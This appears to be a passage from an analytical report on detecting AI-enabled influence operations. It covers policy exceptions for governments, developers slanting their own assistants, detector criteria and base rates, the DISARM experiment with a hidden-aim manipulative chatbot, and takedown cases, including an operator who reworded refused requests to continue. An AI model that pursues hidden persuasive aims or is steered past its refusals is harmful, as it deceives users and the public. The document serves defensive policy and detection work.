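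An outsider can't tell from the public policy what a ministry is allowed to do. When Anthropic first described such contracts, in June 2024, it said its restrictions on disinformation campaigns would remain. The current policy doesn't include that assurance. Nothing suggests that either company has approved anything like the ministry's false citizens, and OpenAI applies its exceptions only to "certain restrictions". But a government that wanted to run a covert campaign abroad, as the US military did against China's vaccine, could describe it as part of its public mission and point out that its own law allowed the campaign.

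Given the case for extra limits on governments, developers should arguably hold ministries to stricter rules than parties, rather than make exceptions for them. A developer could keep most details of a defence contract secret and still publish a list of the rules it will not relax for anyone. Rules against posing as citizens and against covertly influencing a government's own public would be good candidates for that list.

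### When the developer is the persuader

If an outside operator runs the leaning assistant, it is hard to classify under either policy. Users know that the sponsor is the company that made the product, but they don't know that the company is trying to persuade them. Neither policy explicitly requires a sponsor to disclose its intent, so a reviewer would have to rely on the general clauses about manipulation and deception.

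A usage policy does almost nothing to prevent a political slant that the developer itself orders. The policy sets conditions for customers, and the developer writes, interprets and enforces it, and can change it.

The documents on model behaviour are more relevant because they describe what the developer is trying to build. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This commitment is unusual, but it depends on the company continuing to train its models that way. It is also aimed at seizures of power, so it might not cover a developer that nudged millions of people towards its own view of family life.

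A developer has to give its model some values, and Anthropic's published constitution describes the ones the company wants Claude to have. But publishing them discloses only the type of influence, in Bovens's terms, not each instance of it.

When the developer has trained the lean into the model, there may be no instruction to remove, so reviewers also lose the ability to compare answers with and without it. The closest thing to an unaltered version is a copy from before that training, which only the developer may have.

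## What a detector should flag

A usage policy does little unless somebody checks that customers follow it. A detector is any automated or human process that reviews AI use and flags suspected illicit influence campaigns. Developers are well placed to run one because their customers' requests pass through their systems, often before the public sees the result. But they need a procedure, which six separate criteria don't provide.

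### The cases against the criteria

The table shows the verdict for each test case under each criterion, assuming that the vaccine chatbot's warnings are proportionate, the shopping assistant's paid recommendations are unlabeled, and the drama has no opening title naming the state as its sponsor. "Doubt" means that the verdict depends on missing facts or on how strictly the reviewer reads the criterion.

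| Case | Reasoning | Truth | Disclosure | Targeting | Consent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine chatbot | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Campaign texting agent | Pass | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Pass |
| Sponsored shopping assistant | Doubt | Doubt | Fail | Pass | Doubt | Doubt |
| Ministry's false citizens | Pass | Doubt | Fail | Pass | Fail | Doubt |
| Family-size drama | Doubt | Doubt | Fail | Pass | Doubt | Doubt |
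| Leaning assistant | Doubt | Doubt | Fail | Pass | Fail | Doubt |

Suppose a developer wants to allow the vaccine chatbot and the texting agent but stop the false citizens and the leaning assistant. Checking for targeting doesn't help, because the ministry and the assistant's operator treat everyone alike. Banning false statements would let both of them through, and requiring balance would stop the texting agent too. Checking for harm never does more than raise a doubt. A consent test sorts the four correctly only if voters tacitly agree to receive campaign texts, and a reviewer can rarely find out what an audience would have agreed to.

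A developer that could use only one criterion should probably choose disclosure, but sponsors can satisfy it too easily. A retailer can add labels that barely change what people buy, and the leaning assistant's operator can publish its moral outlook on a web page that few users read. A betting company that texts a recovering gambler on payday already meets the criterion if it uses its own name.

### Three ways to combine the criteria

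The simplest rule flags any campaign that fails at least one criterion. If doubts don't count as failures, this rule sorts the cases in the table reasonably well, clearing the first two and flagging the other four. It does worse when the checks make mistakes. If each of six independent checks wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate campaigns, about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) would fail at least one. The rule also gives an unlabelled book recommendation the same flag as an invented crowd of citizens.

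One way to try to fix this is to add up the problems in a weighted score. If each doubt counts one point and each failure two, the texting agent scores 4 and the leaning assistant 7, which seems right, but the shopping assistant, the false citizens and the drama all score 6. A heavier weight on consent would put the false citizens ahead of the other two, but it would be hard to justify except on the grounds that it gives the desired answer. No weights could separate the shopping assistant from the drama, because they have the same verdict on every criterion. A score also lets good conduct make up for bad. The betting company would get credit for its honesty and its signature, neither of which helps the gambler. Scores are still useful for deciding which cases a reviewer should read first.

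Graded responses work better because the developer can match what it does to how much it knows:

- *Allow* persuasion in the sponsor's own name, even if it is one-sided or emotional. The vaccine chatbot belongs here.
- *Ask for the sponsor* when a customer wants material for a large audience and the instructions don't show whose name it will carry. The texting agent passes once the campaign confirms that it identifies itself. The retailer has to label its paid recommendations, and the ministry has to add a title to its drama.
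- *Review* the instructions and a sample of the output when the customer has given the model a hidden goal, wants to exploit people's weaknesses, or is a government trying to change its citizens' values. The drama goes here even with its title, as does the leaning assistant.
- *Refuse* when the plan depends on deceiving people about who is speaking or how many people agree. The false citizens go here, because the ministry has no use for the accounts once it names itself. So does the leaning assistant if its operator won't tell users about the lean.

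A customer can lie when the developer asks about the sponsor, just as the Zurich researchers lied in their instructions by claiming that Reddit users had consented. The question is still worth asking because an honest customer can answer it in a few minutes, and if a dishonest one answers falsely, the developer can later close the account over the lie without having to define manipulation.

### What one message shows

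The easiest evidence to collect is the text of a message, and researchers have tried for years to recognise propaganda from it. In 2020, SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams test language software on shared data, included a propaganda task. Teams had to find passages in news articles that used propaganda and identify which of 14 techniques each one used, such as loaded language, repetition, slogans, flag-waving and appeals to fear. The best system at finding the passages scored about 0.52 on F1, a measure that combines how many passages a system misses with how many it wrongly marks. A perfect system scores 1.

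Language models have improved greatly since then, so the score is a poor measure of what software can do now. But even a perfect system would flag ordinary advocacy, which often uses the same techniques. Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at the Lincoln Memorial repeats "I have a dream" and appeals to American ideals, so the system should mark it for repetition and flag-waving. It should also mark a lifeboat charity's description of a drowning as an appeal to fear. A related SemEval task in 2021 used the more accurate term "persuasion techniques". In Google DeepMind's experiments, the rate of manipulative cues was also a poor guide to how much a conversation influenced people.

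A newer study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), shows how much better a warning system can do when it knows the persuader's aim. The researchers built a chat interface called DISARM ("Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation"). They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

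About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which warned them after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM put a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the suspect phrase, the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's aim in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%.

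These tags came from the AI's own plan for each reply, not from software that read the conversation. The researchers made the AI plan any tactic and aim in advance, and the interface displayed the plan. They had also tried labelling replies from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, so they abandoned that approach.

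The experiment is good evidence that accurate warnings protect people, at least for one conversation. It did not test false warnings, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI. If DISARM had tagged an honest adviser, people might have rejected sound advice just as firmly. Smith and colleagues also showed the notice, tags and explanations together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

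A developer doesn't always have a model's plan, but it usually has something similar, which is the operator's instructions.

### What accounts, campaigns and instructions show

Some patterns are visible only across many of a customer's messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Its operator used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

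The operation mostly promoted moderate political views, and none of its content went viral, so a filter for extreme or popular posts would have missed it. The account's activity revealed the operation, because one customer was running a hundred personas with assigned politics for clients with different aims. An honest campaign would have no reason to tell its bots to respond with humour when accused of being bots, as The Hacker News (2025) reports this operator did.

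To find cases like this, Anthropic runs classifiers on individual requests and responses. It also uses tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, so investigators can look for patterns across them.

Volume is a weaker sign of manipulation than it seems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine further influence operations, including one in Kenya whose operator ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to market shops. An honest marketing agency might also order 50 posts at a time, but this operator asked for posts that looked like spontaneous comments from the public. The retail work was deceptive too, because it passed off a promotional broadcast as ordinary tweets. A rule against posing as the public would catch both uses without requiring the developer to decide which posts were political.

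Some deception is visible only when investigators connect several accounts or websites. Anthropic traced about 70 supposed local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to rewrite the same stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, so a reader of any one site would have seen an ordinary slanted article. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The domains all dated from the same ten-week period, and the sites shared hosting.

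A developer can't gather all this evidence alone. Anthropic says it can't see what happens in an operation once the content is live, so it has to rely on public research and other companies to find out. Two of its nine cases began with outside tips. One tip came from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The other, about the Kenyan case, came from OpenAI, which had found the same operator returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found the other seven cases through its own detection or investigations.

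A customer's instructions are usually the best evidence, because they can show what the customer intends. In Bangladesh, an operator fabricated stories with a program called "fake_news_3.py". An operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates described its network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who uploaded work reports about how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts were coordinated.

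These operators were very careless, which may be why investigators caught them. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and nobody knows how many careful operators it missed. Some operators also learn from refusals. When Claude refused to help with parts of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, the operator reworded the requests to sound more innocent and carried on. A detector should therefore look at what a customer asks for over several weeks, including the requests the model refused.

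A detector shouldn't wait for an operation to attract an audience. Investigators often describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from activity within a single community to wide public exposure. Most of the content Anthropic found had little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic stopped several operations early. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* notes that the scale works poorly for operations that don't need wide exposure, citing the 2025 influence-as-a-service case. A campaign that privately persuades 18 members of a parliament could matter more than a meme with a million views.

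### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when illicit campaigns are rare. Suppose customers run one million persuasive deployments of a developer's models, and 0.1% of them are illicit. The detector catches 95% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones.

Suppose a detector screens one million deployments, of which 1,000 are illicit. It catches 950 of those, but it also flags 2% of the 999,000 legitimate ones, or 19,980. Only 950 of its 20,930 flags, about 4.5%, are correct.

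These rates are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous given how badly text classifiers have done on hard examples. Nobody knows the true share of illicit campaigns. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, about 32% of the flags would be correct.

The developer can raise the share of correct flags by applying a second check to everything the first one flags. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the illicit deployments in that group and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it leaves 855 correct flags and about 400 false ones, so roughly 68% are correct. However, the two checks together miss 145 illicit deployments, compared with 50 for the first check alone.

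The improvement depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. Two text classifiers will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a vaccine chatbot's outbreak warning as fearmongering. The table shows the results if the second check repeats some of the first one's false alarms while still confirming 855 correct flags.

| Share of false alarms the second check repeats | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
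|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 400 | 68% |
| 20% | 3,996 | 18% |
| 50% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 19,980 | 4% |

In the last row, the second check is worse than useless, because it discards 95 correct flags without removing any false ones.

The second check should use a different source of evidence from the first, to keep the two as independent as possible. If the first is based on the messages, the second could be based on the instructions, the sponsor's confirmed identity or where the text appeared. The checks will never be fully independent, because an operator who writes careful messages probably writes careful instructions too.

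These numbers are also a strong reason to use graded responses. If the developer suspended all 20,930 customers after the first check, it would punish 19,980 innocent ones, whereas asking them all who their sponsor was would take a few minutes of each innocent customer's time.

### Finding a two-point lean

The assistant ordered to favour one moral outlook is harder to catch than any of the operations in these takedowns, because no single answer is strong evidence of a slant. Suppose an unslanted assistant would favour each of two outlooks half the time on the reviewers' moral questions, and the operator's order raises one outlook's share to 52%.

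To find a difference this small, reviewers need a large sample. They might accept a 5% risk of seeing a lean in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula then gives the number of answers they need:

n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula divides by the square of the lean, so halving the lean to one point would roughly quadruple the required sample.

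A user who asked ten such questions a week would need more than nine years to collect 4,900 answers and would have to score every one. But if 30 million people each asked one question a week, the operator's order would change which side about 600,000 answers favoured in the first week. Only aggregate testing, which measures thousands of answers together, can find a lean like this.

Reviewers would probably need more answers than that, because someone has to judge which outlook each answer favours and will sometimes be wrong. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a 52% lean looks like 51.2%, and reviewers would need about 13,600 answers to detect it. They also have to vary the questions, since asking 100 questions 49 times each mostly measures how the assistant handles those 100.

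The calculation also assumes that reviewers know the unslanted share is 50%. If a developer instead compared answers given with and without the operator's order, it would need about 9,800 answers from each version if it treated them as separate samples. It could use fewer if it asked both versions the same questions.

### Objections to detection

A detector may show viewpoint bias by treating opinions its owner dislikes more harshly. OpenAI's June 2026 takedown is an awkward example, because the posts said that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on these data centres, and many Americans sincerely make the same complaint. The posts also linked to legitimate news stories about power prices.

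The published evidence of deception doesn't depend on which opinion was being promoted. OpenAI describes users in China who used VPNs to hide their location and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. That would have been just as deceptive if they had praised data centres. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have looked as hard for a campaign that praised them. Anthropic's nine cases are politically mixed, including supporters of governments and of opposition movements, but it attributes none of them to an American operator. This could reflect where such operators work or where Anthropic's investigators look.

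Developers could test for bias by writing pairs of requests that differ only in their politics and checking that the detector flags both versions equally often. They shouldn't expect equal numbers of flags on real campaigns, because one side may deceive more than the other in a given year.

People may avoid saying lawful things if they fear losing their account. A small charity could drop a frightening but accurate appeal because it had heard that the detector flags appeals to fear. The damage is worst near an election, since a campaign that wrongly loses its tools for the last ten days can't make up the time. A developer can limit this harm by letting customers keep working while it asks about the sponsor, and by having a person make any decision to suspend an account.

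People also need a way to contest a finding, so the developer has to publish or share evidence they can answer. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute disputed press reports of the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed had been copied from elsewhere online. Outsiders can check that claim, although they can't inspect OpenAI's login records.

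A detector that reads everything would intrude on voters' privacy, including what they tell a texting agent about their families. Reviewers can avoid much of this by reading the operator's instructions and planned messages first, and opening voters' replies only if the instructions or messages give them a specific reason. Dissidents who are asked to name their sponsor may fear that a government will demand the answer. The developer could ask them whether they pose as other people, without recording their identities.

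Censors can use the same technology. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk notifications. A detector of influence campaigns also collects posts and looks for connections between their authors. If a developer routinely gave the detector's results to a government, it could end up supplying a list of that government's critics.

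An organization that runs a detector has a conflict of interest if it also orders the manipulation. All the takedowns described here concern customers. If a developer ordered a slant in its own assistant, it would also decide whether its detector looked for one. A ministry that ran a detector would have the same conflict over its own fake citizens.

Outsiders could do some of the testing, because a university can afford to collect several thousand answers. They would have to use ordinary people's accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, or the developer might recognise the testers and give them unslanted answers. If they repeated the test after each update, they could detect a new slant without agreeing on what a neutral answer is. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 answers before the update and as many after it. But the answers wouldn't show whether anyone had ordered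 the change. An independent auditor would need to see the company's instructions and training records, and have the right to publish its findings without the company's permission.
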